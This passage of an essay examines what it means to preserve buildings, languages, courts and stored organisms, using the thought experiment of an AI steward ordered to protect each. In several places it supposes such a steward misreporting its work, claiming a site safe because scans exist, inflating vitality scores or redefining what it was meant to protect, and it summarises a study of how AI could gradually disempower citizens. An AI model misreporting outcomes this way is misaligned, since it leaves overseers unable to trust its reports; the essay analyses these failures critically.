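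Villeneuve's first reason was that two architects had surveyed the frame in such detail before the fire that nobody had to guess, which he thought left no choice but to rebuild it. His second reason was craft. Carpenters had found that medieval builders used timber green, straight after felling, rather than storing it for decades as textbooks claimed. The new frame copies the old one truss by truss, and carpenters shaped the green wood with axes, following the grain. For the nineteenth-century spire, they used drier, machine-sawn wood and bolts. Villeneuve calls this authenticity as the Japanese understand it, and hopes Europeans will stop judging authenticity by the age of the material.

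So documented design decided the case, and traditional craft shaped how the builders carried it out. There were some exceptions. Craftsmen in Viollet-le-Duc's time hammered and welded the lead ornaments, but the new ones are cast in one piece because they will last longer. The golden rooster on top of the spire is a new design, with Villeneuve's own face on it. He also took care that nobody could tell the rebuilt parts of the vault from the old, which is hard to reconcile with Article 12. He argues that the archives record what the restorers did, and that nobody would want to see the repairs on the *Mona Lisa*. That may be a good argument about beauty, but visitors still cannot tell from the building itself which stones are new.

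Villeneuve admits that the decision depended on when it was made. If the cathedral had burnt in the 1980s, he says, nobody would have rebuilt Viollet-le-Duc's spire, because architects then were fascinated by modern techniques. The committee's view of Viollet-le-Duc also changed over time. It deferred listing Carcassonne in 1985 because of his alterations, then listed the town in 1997 partly because of them.

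Politics also affects the committee's decisions. Brumann has observed its meetings since 2009 and describes rushed debates in which delegates, many of them diplomats with no training in conservation, trade support for one another's sites. He also finds that the committee and ICOMOS have been more lenient toward reconstructions in Europe than elsewhere. In 1988 the committee listed the medieval city of Rhodes even though ICOMOS had dismissed its reconstructions as "grandiose pastiches". A steward that tried to learn what authenticity means from past decisions would also learn some of this political and regional bias.

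### Palmyra and the charge of fakery

Palmyra, the ancient city in Syria, is a harder case than Notre-Dame, because what people valued there was already a ruin. Its recent destruction started a debate about whether to rebuild it. Matthes (2017), in *Authenticity and the Aesthetic Experience of History*, quotes two opponents of rebuilding. The critic Jonathan Jones wrote that Palmyra "must not be turned into a fake replica of its former glory", and that it is never legitimate to replace lost parts of ancient monuments with modern materials. The archaeologist Bill Finlayson worried that rebuilding would set a precedent. If people come to think a rebuilt monument is as authentic as the original, destroying monuments may seem less serious. This is much the same as the worry that de-extinction will make people careless about living species.

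The philosopher Carolyn Korsmeyer offers a deeper objection to replicas. She argues that genuinely old things give people a special experience, because touching one makes a person a link in a chain that leads back to its maker and everyone else who has touched it. A replica breaks that chain, which is why people are disappointed when they learn they have been admiring one.

Matthes accepts that people have such experiences but doubts that age and touch explain them. Crowds gather to see the text of Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, though one of his socks would put them in touch with him just as well. Their knowledge of the history must therefore be part of what moves them. He argues that this knowledge can move people even without old material. A museum in Vermont plays recordings of what the local wildlife would have sounded like in earlier periods. The soundtrack is a modern fabrication, since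 nobody recorded those birds in 1875, but listeners can still feel that it takes them back in time. If so, emphasizing original material excludes some worthwhile experiences of the past. He suggests asking how a rebuilt Palmyra could teach people about the ruins, their destruction and the politics of Syria.

The birdsong example does show that a replica can be worth having, but not that it is the original or can replace it. The museum also isn't deceiving anyone, whereas the antique dealer in another of Matthes's examples, who puts a false patina on clocks he has cleaned too well, might be. The argument doesn't answer Finlayson either, who worries about what people will do if they believe that monuments can be brought back.

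The case for rebuilding is stronger where people lived in the place they lost. In *What's Wrong with Fakes?*, Piazzoni (2020) points out that after disasters residents often want their city back as it was, while most heritage scholars reject identical reconstruction as fake or undemocratic. She argues that people can build a real sense of the past in a rebuilt place, and that experts who oppose such rebuilding in the name of justice may impose their own universal standard. This is persuasive for a town whose people have come home to it, but less so for a ruin that nobody lived in, or where a government wants the old streets back mainly for tourists.

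Suppose a team had scanned one of Palmyra's arches to the millimetre before its destruction. A steward could use the scan in at least three ways. The steward could work out where each surviving block belongs and put the blocks back, which the Venice Charter allows even for excavated ruins. It could have a machine carve new blocks for the gaps, which the charter allows only as far as the arch needs them to stand and regain its form, and only if visitors can recognise them as new. Or it could build a complete copy in another city, which would not harm the ruin, and nobody need confuse the two. A Chinese copy of the Austrian town of Hallstatt has not put Hallstatt's identity in doubt.

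In all three cases the scan records shape. It may contain nothing about the mortar, the inside of the stones or how a mason held the chisel. If the steward reported that Palmyra was safe because it had the files, it would make the same mistake as the librarian's system that scanned Tolstoy's manuscript and then pulped it.

### Does Nara let anything pass?

Once use, spirit and feeling all count towards authenticity, it is hard to say what would fail the test. Brumann thinks the Nara Document broadened the meaning of authenticity without defining it precisely, and that in World Heritage decisions it now seems that "anything goes". Stovel reports that many commentators have complained about unscrupulous practitioners who do as they like and call it local culture. Luxen calls the Nara Document's sentence rejecting fixed criteria questionable, and is glad that the World Heritage guidelines leave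 it out.

The Nara Document requires more than an appeal to culture. Suppose a mayor wants to replace a ruined castle with a concrete one and calls the new building true to the castle's spirit. Under paragraph 9, the mayor would have to show from credible sources what people value about the castle. If the letters, local histories and interviews were all about the broken towers and the ivy, the claim would fail. The answer can differ from site to site, but it can still be checked against evidence.

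This works only if someone has written down the values before the project begins. Otherwise the mayor can build first and look for suitable values afterwards. The main text of the Nara Document doesn't require this, though an appendix by Stovel suggests documenting what authenticity means at each site to guide later treatment. Luxen would require each community to state explicitly which values make a site outstanding, and every later intervention to respect them rigorously. Stovel wrote that he would have added an article requiring projects to respect the values local people had already agreed on, the sources behind those values, and the ways the community itself changes its heritage.

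With these additions, the objection is much weaker as a criticism of the doctrine, but it is still a fair criticism of practice. Luxen mentions the sites of Al Ain in the United Arab Emirates, which the committee listed even though ICOMOS had found no adequate justification for the reconstruction there.

Stovel's appendix also recommends updating the assessment as values change. This is sensible, since Viollet-le-Duc's reputation did change, but it also lets a steward excuse a failure by redefining what it was meant to protect. A steward could rename a dying reed marsh "mixed brackish wetland", and one that had already poured the concrete could update the assessment to say that strength was what mattered all along. The Venice Charter's rule that the person in charge may not decide alone which layers to destroy would be a useful safeguard here too.

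### What the steward would need to know

The order "Protect this monument" would require different work at each of these sites. The table gives one reasonable reading of what each order would have to contain.

| Site | What matters most | What the steward may replace | The mistake to forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hōryūji | Ancient timber and joinery | Rotten parts, with matching wood and joints | Rebuilding everything because Ise does |
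| Ise | Worship, design and inherited skill | Every hall, at the appointed time | Preserving the present halls and ending the cycle |
| Warsaw | The post-war reconstruction | Decayed parts, to match the post-war work | Demolishing it for a more accurate old town |
| Notre-Dame | Surviving fabric, documented design and craft | What the fire destroyed, from the surveys | Inventing where the surveys give out |
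| Palmyra | The remaining ancient stones | Very little | Filling the gaps because a scan makes it easy |

The order would also have to state which consideration takes priority when two conflict. At Notre-Dame, the builders put durability ahead of craft when they cast the lead ornaments, and beauty ahead of legibility when they hid the joins in the vault. Villeneuve could make those choices because he was the chief architect and could defend them in public. A steward with only a list of valued features would have no basis for such choices.

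Craft needs particular care when the steward is a machine. A robot could probably learn to cut green oak so that the axe marks looked right, and the roof would pass any inspection of its material and design. Whether it also passed on craft would depend on whether the order was to produce a certain kind of beam or to keep carpenters who know how to make one. At Ise, people's part in the work is fairly clearly among the things being preserved, since 740 people from one neighbourhood pulled the cypress log to the shrine when a lorry could have taken it there in a few minutes.

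## Speakers: what it takes for a language to survive

A language depends on people even more than Ise does, because a hall remains after its carpenters are gone, but only records remain of a language that people have stopped speaking. Languages can also change more completely than most buildings. Few English speakers today can read *Beowulf*, a poem from about the eighth century, without lessons, yet scholars call its language Old English and treat it as an earlier stage of modern English.

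The usual explanation is that there was never a break. The poet is connected to a speaker today by about forty generations of children who learned to speak from the people around them. Parents and children understood one another in every generation, but that can't be what makes it one language, because understanding, unlike identity, is not transitive. The poet would not understand us, even though he would have understood his grandchildren and they would have understood theirs.

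The chain alone is too loose a test. French and Italian both go back to Latin through unbroken generations of speakers. Since they are two languages, they can't both be Latin, any more than both of Hobbes's ships could be the one Theseus sailed. Linguists therefore look at several conditions:

- transmission: children learn the language from older speakers;
- community: people use it with one another;
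- structural continuity: its grammar and sounds develop from earlier ones and do not come from another language;
- recognition: its speakers regard it as their language.

In the history of English, these conditions have mostly been met at the same time. When a language is dying, or when people try to revive one, some are met without the others.

### UNESCO's scale

UNESCO's *Language Vitality and Endangerment* (2003) turns most of these conditions into indicators. It lists nine factors, eight of them with grades from 0 to 5. The most widely used is transmission between generations. A language gets a 5 if people of all ages speak it, a 3 if its speakers are mostly of the parents' generation or older, a 2 if they are mostly grandparents, and a 0 if there are none. The number of speakers has no grades because no fixed figure is safe, although a small community is always at risk.

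None of the factors measures whether a language keeps its structure, so a language could change beyond recognition and still get top grades. A language whose speakers all know a second one could also get top grades, since UNESCO does not regard multilingualism in itself as a threat.

The experts tell users not to add up the grades. To see why, suppose only the grandparents in a community speak its language, and an authority orders an AI steward to protect it. The steward records the grandparents thoroughly and uses the recordings to produce news sites, audiobooks and a chatbot. Fifteen years later, most of the grandparents have died.

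| Factor | At the start | Fifteen years later |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission between generations | 2 | 1 |
| Share of the community who speak it | 2 | 1 |
| Situations in which people use it | 2 | 1 |
| Use in new media | 0 | 4 |
| Teaching and reading materials | 1 | 3 |
| Government policy | 3 | 3 |
| The community's attitude | 4 | 4 |
| Documentation | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 22 |

The total has risen by almost half while the language has nearly disappeared from daily life. A careful assessor might refuse to give a 4 for new media, because a chatbot's output doesn't mean anyone is using the language. UNESCO already marks down limited use, such as half an hour of radio a week. But its experts wrote in 2003 and had no reason to specify that the broadcaster must be a person.

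The recordings are still worth having. According to UNESCO, nobody can revive an extinct language without adequate documentation.

### Hebrew and its second parent

Hebrew is the best-known example of a revived language. According to Zuckermann's *Hybridity versus Revivability* (2009), people had stopped speaking it as a mother tongue by the second century AD. For more than 1,700 years, Jews prayed and wrote in it, and sometimes used it to talk to Jews from other countries, but no child grew up speaking it. In the late nineteenth century, Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, a group of schoolteachers and other enthusiasts in Palestine began to speak it, and a community of speakers formed early in the twentieth century. It is now the mother tongue of most Israeli Jews.

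Zuckermann argues that this community speaks a new language, which he calls "Israeli". Almost all the revivalists had grown up speaking Yiddish. They deliberately took their words from Hebrew, but carried over Yiddish sounds and sentence patterns without meaning to. For example, everyday Israeli speech uses the same form of "ten" for boys and girls, while older Hebrew uses a different form for each. The first speakers also influenced the language far more than later ones. Zuckermann estimates that a few hundred Russian speakers at the beginning affected it more than the million who arrived at the end of the twentieth century.

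He suspects that other revivals will produce hybrids too. The Hebrew revivalists were extraordinarily determined to speak pure Hebrew and had extensive records, but they still couldn't do it.

Zuckermann denies that Israelis speak Hebrew with a lot of European influence in the way that Italians speak Italian with some American influence. Italian had native speakers to absorb the influence, he argues, and Hebrew had none. Revived Hebrew resembles the huia that scientists might make from a kokako cell. Written texts supplied the design, as museum specimens would for the huia, but the revivalists' habits of speech descended from Yiddish. Zuckermann himself, in *A New Vision for Israeli Hebrew*, compares a language to a species rather than to a single organism.

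The language columnist Philologos objects, in The Forward's *Hebrew vs. Israeli*, that even the least educated Israeli can understand every word of the opening verse of Isaiah, while English speakers can make nothing of *Beowulf*. English is also a hybrid, since French transformed it after the Norman Conquest, and nobody wants to rename it "Neo-Anglo-French". This is a good reply to anyone who thinks mixture alone makes a new language, but a weaker reply to the point about native speakers. Philologos says Hebrew changed so little because nobody spoke it. The ease of reading Isaiah therefore shows how well the texts survived, but the chain of speakers was still broken.

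Philologos also suggests that a modern language gets a new name if its ancestor had several descendants that people need to tell apart, as Latin did, and keeps the old name if there was only one, as with Greek. This describes how people name languages quite well, but it can't settle whether a modern language is the same language as its ancestor. If every Romance language except French had died out, people might now call French "modern Latin", though French itself would be the same.

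In *Is Modern Hebrew Standard Average European?*, the linguist Amir Zeldes tests the European part of the claim against a list of features that linguists had drawn up to describe typical European languages, such as a past tense formed with "have" and a change of word order in yes-or-no questions. Modern Hebrew is far from the European type on most of them, and where it does match, the revival is usually not the reason. Many of its European turns of phrase also occur in Arabic, which is still considered Semitic despite them. For example, each language also uses its word for a current of water to mean an electric current.

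This takes away some of Zuckermann's evidence, but type and ancestry are separate matters, and a language with two parents might resemble only one of them. The case studies in *Historical Continuity in the Emergence of Modern Hebrew* also suggest that Hebrew did not always develop in a straight line, which makes it harder to tell true continuity from the mere appearance of it.

If an AI steward were told to protect Hebrew, whether the language counts as preserved would depend on what the person giving the order meant by "Hebrew". People never stopped using Hebrew for prayer and study, so that use needed no revival. Parents stopped passing it down as a native language in antiquity, and no later success can undo that break. Today, Israeli children grow up in a community that speaks the modern language and accepts the name Hebrew for it, which is probably all most of the revivalists' supporters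 would have asked for.

### Myaamia and the word "extinct"

Myaamia is the language of the Miami people, who come from Indiana. Boarding schools forbade Miami children to speak it. By the 1960s it had mostly gone out of use, and reference works listed it as extinct. In the 1990s Miami people began to learn it again from about three hundred years of written records. Leonard (2011), in *Challenging "Extinction" through Modern Miami Language Practices*, describes a twelve-year-old at a language camp who couldn't see how she could be speaking a dead language.

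Leonard, a linguist and a member of the tribe, reports that the community rejects "extinct" and says the language was sleeping. He considers "sleeping" more accurate as well as more polite, because the language was never beyond recovery. The Endangered Languages Project's *Miami-Illinois* entry now classes it as "awakening". The University of Leeds' *Rethinking language extinction* similarly contrasts languages with animals, since a species ends when its last member dies, whereas a lost language lingers in place names, songs and the numerals people use for counting sheep.

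A language without speakers differs from the extinct huia because people can learn the language from good records. The huia left museum skins, but no living bird can learn to be a huia from them. A few place names would not be enough to save a language, because nobody can learn to form a sentence from them. The word "sleeping" also suits the Miami better than it would suit a steward, because the Miami are learning the language they describe. A steward could call recorded languages "sleeping" when nobody was learning them, and so hide its losses as the steward with the stored DNA could.

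The Miami also set their own goals. They want a confident Miami identity, ties to the community, an understanding of the culture and some ability in the language, but they don't expect every member of the tribe to become fluent. A blogger once gave the revival a 1% chance of success, and Leonard objects that people who make such predictions never ask what the Miami want. By 2011 a few families had begun to pass the language on to their children.

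A community is entitled to choose such goals, but they change what the steward is protecting. The steward could meet most of them even if very few people spoke the language fluently. It would then have protected a people's connection to their language more than the language's everyday use. The order should specify which the community wants.

### Purism for and against

Outsiders often ask Miami speakers whether what they speak is really Myaamia. Leonard wonders why linguists call a change "attrition" in a small language and "change" in a large one. The linguist Nancy Dorian found in the 1990s that purism, the demand that speakers keep to a traditional or unmixed form, can hinder a revival. Leonard quotes Anne Goodfellow, who studied Kwak'wala, an Indigenous language of western Canada. The number of younger speakers was growing, but people thought the revival was failing because the young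 did not talk like the elders. Goodfellow called the belief in a pure form the greatest obstacle to keeping Native American languages alive.

In *Standardization and vitality*, Daniel (2023) defends purism. She agrees that no language is pure, and points out that even the Welsh words for "arm" and "bridge" come from Latin. She is concerned with the rate of change. If Welsh speakers take the English word for every new thing, they mix the languages more and more, and Welsh comes to seem unfit for technical or official work. She thinks they should coin their own words instead. Tibetan purists reject words from Mandarin but accept them from English, Hindi and Mongolian, which suggests that they are resisting a powerful neighbour rather than foreign words in general.

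The two positions are more compatible than they look, because a committee can offer a Welsh word for a new device without anyone correcting teenagers' grammar. The harm Goodfellow describes comes from telling new speakers that their speech doesn't count, and an AI steward could easily do this by accident. If it learned Kwak'wala from recordings of elders, its spelling checker would underline whatever young people write differently.

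### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers. Kenneth Wehr, a young German fascinated by Greenland, took over the Greenlandic Wikipedia in about 2021. According to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025), he began by deleting almost all of it. Eurac Research's *Greenland*, which summarises the investigation, says that people who did not speak Greenlandic had filled much of the site with machine translations. These looked plausible to outsiders but contained meaningless words and absurd factual errors.

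The Wikimedia movement's Language Committee has since accepted a proposal to close the site. According to Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, it did so because only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in twenty years, most articles were short or unintelligible, and nonsense from translation programs could misrepresent the language. The site had never had a community of Greenlandic writers for machine translation to drive out, and closing it probably did the language little harm.

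Other editions have the same problem. MIT Technology Review reports an estimate that 40% to 60% of the articles in four African-language editions were uncorrected machine translations, and its audit of the edition in Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, found some too. The "doom spiral" in the title is a feedback loop that arises because translation programs learn from text on the internet, and Wikipedia may be a large part of that text for a small language. When people paste a program's mistakes into an article, later programs learn from them.

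Large Wikipedia editions get bad translations too, but they have more people to catch them. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes an organisation that pays translators and uses language models for most of the work. An editor, Ilyas Lebleu, looked up the source for one draft about a French noble family and found that the cited page didn't mention the family. That sort of check requires someone who can read the article, and the Greenlandic edition had hardly anyone who could.

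Better programs would remove the nonsense but leave another problem. Suppose an AI steward told to protect Greenlandic publishes 100,000 grammatically flawless articles, while Greenlanders write 500 a year. After ten years, Greenlanders have written 5,000 articles, less than 5% of the total. When a new disease or device needs a name, the steward's choice is on thousands of pages before any Greenlander has suggested one, and schoolbooks and spelling checkers then copy it. The language still has 60,000 speakers, and their children still learn it, but its speakers no longer have much say in how it develops. UNESCO's experts wrote that speakers, "not outsiders", maintain or abandon languages, but here the steward, an outsider, would make decisions that speakers used to make by talking.

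### Tools that speakers run

Some Inuit developers and their partners want to use AI without giving up that control. *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* (Baker, 2026) describes two projects. Robin Anawak, a researcher in Iqaluit, is building a translation tool for learners. Heritage Lab, a company in Nunavik, the Inuit region of northern Quebec, has made an Inuktitut translation tool with community members, who helped ensure it was accurate.

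Ali Mehdi, a senior director at Heritage Lab, told Baker that ChatGPT answers questions in Inuktitut with "gibberish" because its makers took Inuit data without consent. Consent and quality are separate problems, since a company could produce fluent Inuktitut from excellent data it took without asking, or get permission and still produce gibberish because it had too little text. But community control could help with both, because the people who can refuse to hand over a recording can also tell when a sentence is wrong. UNESCO reported in 2003 that speakers were already demanding informed consent, a veto and a say over how researchers published their results, and the same terms would suit an AI steward.

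Baker reports no test results for either tool, so the case for them still depends on who controls them. A translation tool might help a teenager learn Inuktitut, or it might let her get by without learning it, and counting translations would not show which had happened. Statistics Canada's survey of Indigenous peoples already includes a more useful measure, which is how well people speak the language. Younger Inuit were less likely to speak Inuktitut very well in 2022 than in 2017.

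## Rules and functions: when an institution survives only in name

A court carries on even though it loses all its judges within a few decades, whereas a small language is in danger when its older speakers die. The court keeps mostly its rules and its function. Either can disappear while the other remains, so an AI told to protect a court needs to know which of them makes it the same court.

### Aristotle's chorus

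When a democracy replaced a tyranny in ancient Greece, some citizens refused to honour old contracts, arguing that the tyrant had made them, not the state. In *Politics*, Aristotle saw that this raised the question of when a state is still the same state. He thought it superficial to look only at the place and the people, because he defined a state as a partnership of citizens in a constitution, meaning the arrangement of its offices, especially the highest. If that arrangement changes, he argued, the state becomes a different one, just as a tragic chorus differs from a comic one even when the same people sing in both.

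Aristotle's test seems too strict for countries. France is on its fifth republic, but hardly anyone thinks it became a different country with each one. Aristotle allows that people may go on using the old name, but his test works better for a system of government than for a country. France continued after the Fourth Republic ended in 1958, much as an upland could remain after a Welsh moor was gone.

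He also calls it "quite another question" whether a new government should keep the old one's agreements. So a steward that managed a city's pensions could accept everything he says about identity and still have to pay those pensions after a revolution.

### How a court outlasts its judges

The US Supreme Court decided the abortion case *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, and Stephen Breyer joined the court in 1994. A set never changes its members, so if the court were the set of justices that included Breyer, it couldn't have decided the case. The obvious fix is to say that "the Supreme Court" refers at any time to the justices serving at that time.

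In 2004 the philosopher Gabriel Uzquiano posed a puzzle for this answer. Suppose the Senate appoints all the justices, and nobody else, to a Special Committee on Judicial Ethics. The court and the committee now have exactly the same members. But only the court has the power to interpret the constitution, and one can be in session when the other is not. Uzquiano concluded that the court is more than its current members.

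López de Sa (2007), in *The Chief Supreme Court Justice*, replies that the same argument would turn one person into two. If the committee elects the Chief Justice as its head, the Chief Justice and the head of the committee have different powers and chair different sessions, but nobody infers that they are two people. The puzzle may therefore only concern how titles work. According to Pagano (2023), most philosophers still regard a group as one thing, while Uzquiano's later work belongs to the minority that regards it as many. Uzquiano argues in that work, *Groups*, that a group at a given time is nothing more than its members as they meet some complex condition.

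A steward can leave that dispute open, because on either view, keeping the justices safe and well while taking away their power to decide cases would not protect the court.

It is harder to say how much of the arrangement has to last. Fine (2020), in *The Identity of Social Groups*, holds that a principle determines who and what makes up a group at each time, and how they are related. He argues that this structure can change, since a company can reorganise itself completely and a country can change its system of government after a revolution. He imagines a society, the Inconstants, whose policy is to restructure itself radically every year. A steward that kept the Inconstants in their present structure would destroy the society, because it would prevent them from following that policy.

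If neither a group's members nor its structure has to last, the way the group changes might connect its stages. Rust, in *Institutional Genidentity*, illustrates this with Nomic, a game by the philosopher Peter Suber in which players can change every rule, including the rule for changing rules. Rust argues that as long as each change follows the rules then in force, the players finish the same game they started, even if none of the original rules is left. He thinks the same is true of constitutions that provide for their own amendment.

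This explains how a university can still be the same institution after eight centuries of reform. But it also means that if a parliament turned a democracy into a dictatorship by lawful steps, the result would count as the same legal order.

### Amending a constitution or replacing it

Lawyers have developed several tests to stop that from happening. One comes from Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' part in making laws, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy.

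Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2009) used this test to review the Treaty of Lisbon, which reformed the European Union. The judges said they had to check whether the treaty respected the "inviolable core content" of Germany's constitutional identity. They said European unification had to leave member states enough room to shape their own economic, cultural and social life. The court upheld the law approving the treaty, but it found that an accompanying law gave the two houses of parliament too little say in European decisions, and it barred Germany from completing ratification until that was fixed.

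India's constitution does not list provisions that cannot be amended, so its judges had to find the limit themselves. Bhatia (2022) explains in *Basic Structure and Tiered Amendment Processes* that the basic structure doctrine rests on the idea that a power to amend a constitution does not include a power to repeal it. Judges applying it consider whether an amendment damages or destroys the constitution's core identity. India's Supreme Court adopted the doctrine in *Kesavananda Bharati v State of Kerala* (1973), where it upheld most of the disputed changes but struck down a clause that would have kept certain laws from judicial review. Critics object that the doctrine lets unelected judges overrule very large parliamentary majorities, and the judges also decide what belongs to the basic structure.

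The legal scholar Richard Albert (2020) offers a third test, which is whether the constitution after a change is consistent with the one before. In *Constitutional Amendment in Constitutional Democracies*, he counts a change as an amendment if it corrects, elaborates, reforms or restores a constitution in a way that fits its existing framework. He calls a change that transforms the constitution's identity, fundamental rights or structure a "dismemberment", whatever politicians call it.

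In 2021, President Uhuru Kenyatta's government wanted to pass a bill with 74 amendments to Kenya's constitution. *Constitutional Amendment and Dismemberment in Kenya* (Albert, 2021) reports that at least four of the seven judges on the Court of Appeal referred to dismemberment in rejecting it. They and the High Court held that a change to the basic structure would need civic education, public participation, a constituent assembly and a referendum. *The BBI Judgment* also quotes the High Court's view that Kenyans meant to protect the basic structure from "destruction through gradual amendments".

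In 2022 Kenya's Supreme Court agreed that the bill was invalid because the public had not had a proper part in it, but rejected the four-step procedure by six votes to one. The constitution already required a referendum or a popular initiative for changes to its most important provisions. Bhatia thinks this rightly moves some of the burden of protecting the constitution from the judges to the people.

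None of these tests shows whether a change is good. Albert's best example is a pair of American amendments. In 1861 Congress approved a Thirteenth Amendment that would have protected slavery from federal interference, and three states ratified it before the Civil War stopped ratification. The Thirteenth Amendment that the country eventually adopted abolished slavery. Albert classes the first as a true amendment, because it fitted a constitution that already protected slavery in several places, and the second as a dismemberment. A steward told to preserve the constitution's identity would therefore have supported the amendment protecting slavery and opposed the one abolishing it.

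Albert opposes unamendable clauses, which appear in more than half of the constitutions written since 1989. He argues that they deprive later generations of a democratic right. The objection is that a majority can take the same right from everyone who comes later with a single vote. Still, the slavery example is a reason not to let a steward treat a constitution's identity as sacred. It is more sensible to require more people to agree to larger changes.

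### When the procedures outlast the function

All three tests are designed to catch changes in the rules, but an institution can also stop working while its rules stay the same. Albert notes that the Soviet constitution of 1936 gave citizens more rights on paper than anyone else in the world had.

Turkey's decline was recent enough to measure. The American organisation Freedom House scores countries out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties. Turkey's score fell from 53 for 2015 to 38 for 2016, the year of a failed coup and the start of a long state of emergency. It fell again to 32 for 2017, when Turkey's rating changed from Partly Free to Not Free. In April 2017 voters narrowly approved replacing the parliamentary system with a powerful presidency. In *Symposium on “Constitutional Amendment and Dismemberment”*, Albert cites Turkey as an example of a constitution dismembered from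 democratic to authoritarian. But Turkey had lost 15 of those 21 points before the referendum, so a steward that watched only the text of the constitution would have noticed the problem too late.

A steward that watched procedures would have done no better. Turnout was about 85% in the referendum and 86% in the 2018 presidential election, which is high for a democracy. The Constitutional Court also still heard cases and issued rulings, but when it ruled in January 2018 that the detention of two journalists, Mehmet Altan and Şahin Alpay, violated their rights, lower courts refused to release them.

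Freedom House's scores are experts' judgements, and Turkish elections could still change who governed, as when the opposition won Istanbul in 2019. But unlike turnout, the scores at least reflect whether people can use their rights.

### Institutions that no longer need people

In Turkey, identifiable people weakened the institutions, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could hollow out a state without anyone intending it. They think states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, but perhaps more because states need them to work and pay taxes, to serve as soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, and to apply the law with some discretion. For example, states that live on oil revenue have less need for taxes, and they tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

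AI could weaken a government's reliance on its citizens in several ways at once. If AI systems produced most of the wealth, guarded the streets and interpreted the law, a government would lose little by ignoring its citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law was. Each system could do exactly what its users asked while the state as a whole did less and less of what people wanted. Competition between states would make it hard for any one of them to hold back from using AI in this way.

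*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one by Kasirzadeh. It points out that such scenarios assume, sometimes without saying so, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption needs a defence, because people who are losing their incomes and their say in government have good reason to interrupt the process while they still can. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would make resistance harder. This is plausible, but how strong that influence would be is unknown.

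Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument. Most do little paid work, and many receive more from the state than they pay in tax, yet governments court them because they vote. So votes can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that votes have this power only because human officials count them and human soldiers would hesitate to help a government that ignored the result. The question is then whether elections would still bind a government once machines did those jobs. No country has tried this, so the oil states are the nearest evidence, but only a partial comparison, since Norway has plenty of oil and is still a healthy democracy.

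### Three orders for one court

Suppose a country's appeal court has thirty judges, sitting in ten panels of three, and decides 6,000 appeals a year. People wait two years for a decision. The law requires three judges to sign every ruling. Each panel works 1,600 hours a year, which gives it two hours and forty minutes for each appeal. The government proposes that an AI system draft every ruling and that a single panel read and sign them all. The wait would fall to two weeks, and the panel would have sixteen minutes for each appeal. An AI steward has been told to protect the court, and its response depends on how its instructions were worded.

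If the steward is told to keep the rules, it approves the change, since three judges will still sign every ruling. It would also have to reject a reform that gave two judges a whole day for each appeal.

If the order is to keep the function, the answer depends on what the court is for. Suppose it is for deciding appeals quickly and correctly, and an audit finds errors in 2% of the AI's drafts and 5% of the old rulings. The steward approves, and next year the steward has no reason to keep the last three judges. But suppose the court also exists so that a person who understands the case can refuse to apply the law cruelly. Sixteen minutes is probably too little for that, so the steward objects. The order has to include that purpose, because the steward couldn't learn it from the audit.

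If the steward is ordered to keep the members' authority to change both the rules and the function, it first has to know who the members are. For a public court, they are presumably the citizens, acting through parliament or a referendum, not the thirty judges. The steward then leaves the decision to them and makes sure they could reverse it. If twenty-seven judges leave and young lawyers stop training to replace them, parliament could vote fifteen years later to bring back the old panels and find nobody to appoint. Ise would have the same trouble finding carpenters after two missed rebuildings. The steward might therefore ask parliament to keep several panels working without AI drafts, which would also give the audit something to compare the drafts with.

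The third order is best for most institutions, because people can use that authority to correct mistakes in the rules or in the description of the function. But it protects little if members of parliament ask the same AI system how to vote. They could also vote, freely and with full information, to abolish the court or give up their power to restore it. Whoever gives the order and wants the steward to resist even such a vote has to name something that no vote may change, as the Germans did, and accept Albert's objection that this binds people who never agreed to it.

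## Storage: frozen cells, seed banks and life in confinement

Parliament could bring back the court's old panels only if some lawyers still knew how to sit on them. A steward of plants or animals might hope to avoid that problem by freezing some of them. In liquid nitrogen, at about −196 °C, the reactions that make tissue decay almost stop. Most of the danger comes during cooling and thawing, when ice crystals can burst cells, so technicians first dry the tissue or add chemicals that keep ice from forming. But the steward can recover only what was stored, and different stores hold very different parts of an organism.

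| In the store | What it holds | What people still have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | A plant embryo with its own food | Soil, water and light |
| Animal embryo | A whole animal at its earliest stage | A womb or its equivalent |
| Cell line (cells that multiply in a dish) | One animal's DNA, in living cells | An egg emptied of its own nucleus, and a womb |
| Sperm | Half of one male's DNA | A living female |
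| Sequence data | The order of the letters in the DNA, often with gaps | A relative's living cell to edit, then an egg and a womb |

Seeds need the least help to grow into living organisms, and one lotus seed from an ancient lake bed sprouted after 1,000 to 1,500 years, according to *A novel nematode species from the Siberian permafrost shares adaptive mechanisms*. Sequence data needs the most help because scientists have to synthesise the DNA. Novak (2018), in *De-Extinction*, put the longest stretch of DNA anyone had synthesised at 770,000 letters, while one animal chromosome can have hundreds of millions. Cloning from a cell line is easier than working from sequence data, but it may be impossible for birds and reptiles because scientists can't reach the egg's nucleus at the right stage, according to *De-extinction technology and its application to conservation*.

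Nothing in the table holds learned behaviour or relations with other species. Novak, who works for the conservation organisation Revive & Restore, points out that even an animal with a perfect set of genes needs the right upbringing and surroundings. Scientists might find the gene that made passenger pigeons so sociable, put it into another pigeon, and see no effect until they raised the bird in a colony.

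Some samples also die in the freezer. *Improvement and Innovation of Cryopreservation and In Vitro Methods* reports that a German collection froze buds from 180 samples of wild apple over ten years, and that more than 40% of the material was viable in only 116 of them. Researchers sometimes use "survival" even for tissue that stays green after thawing but never becomes a healthy plant.

### A flower from the permafrost

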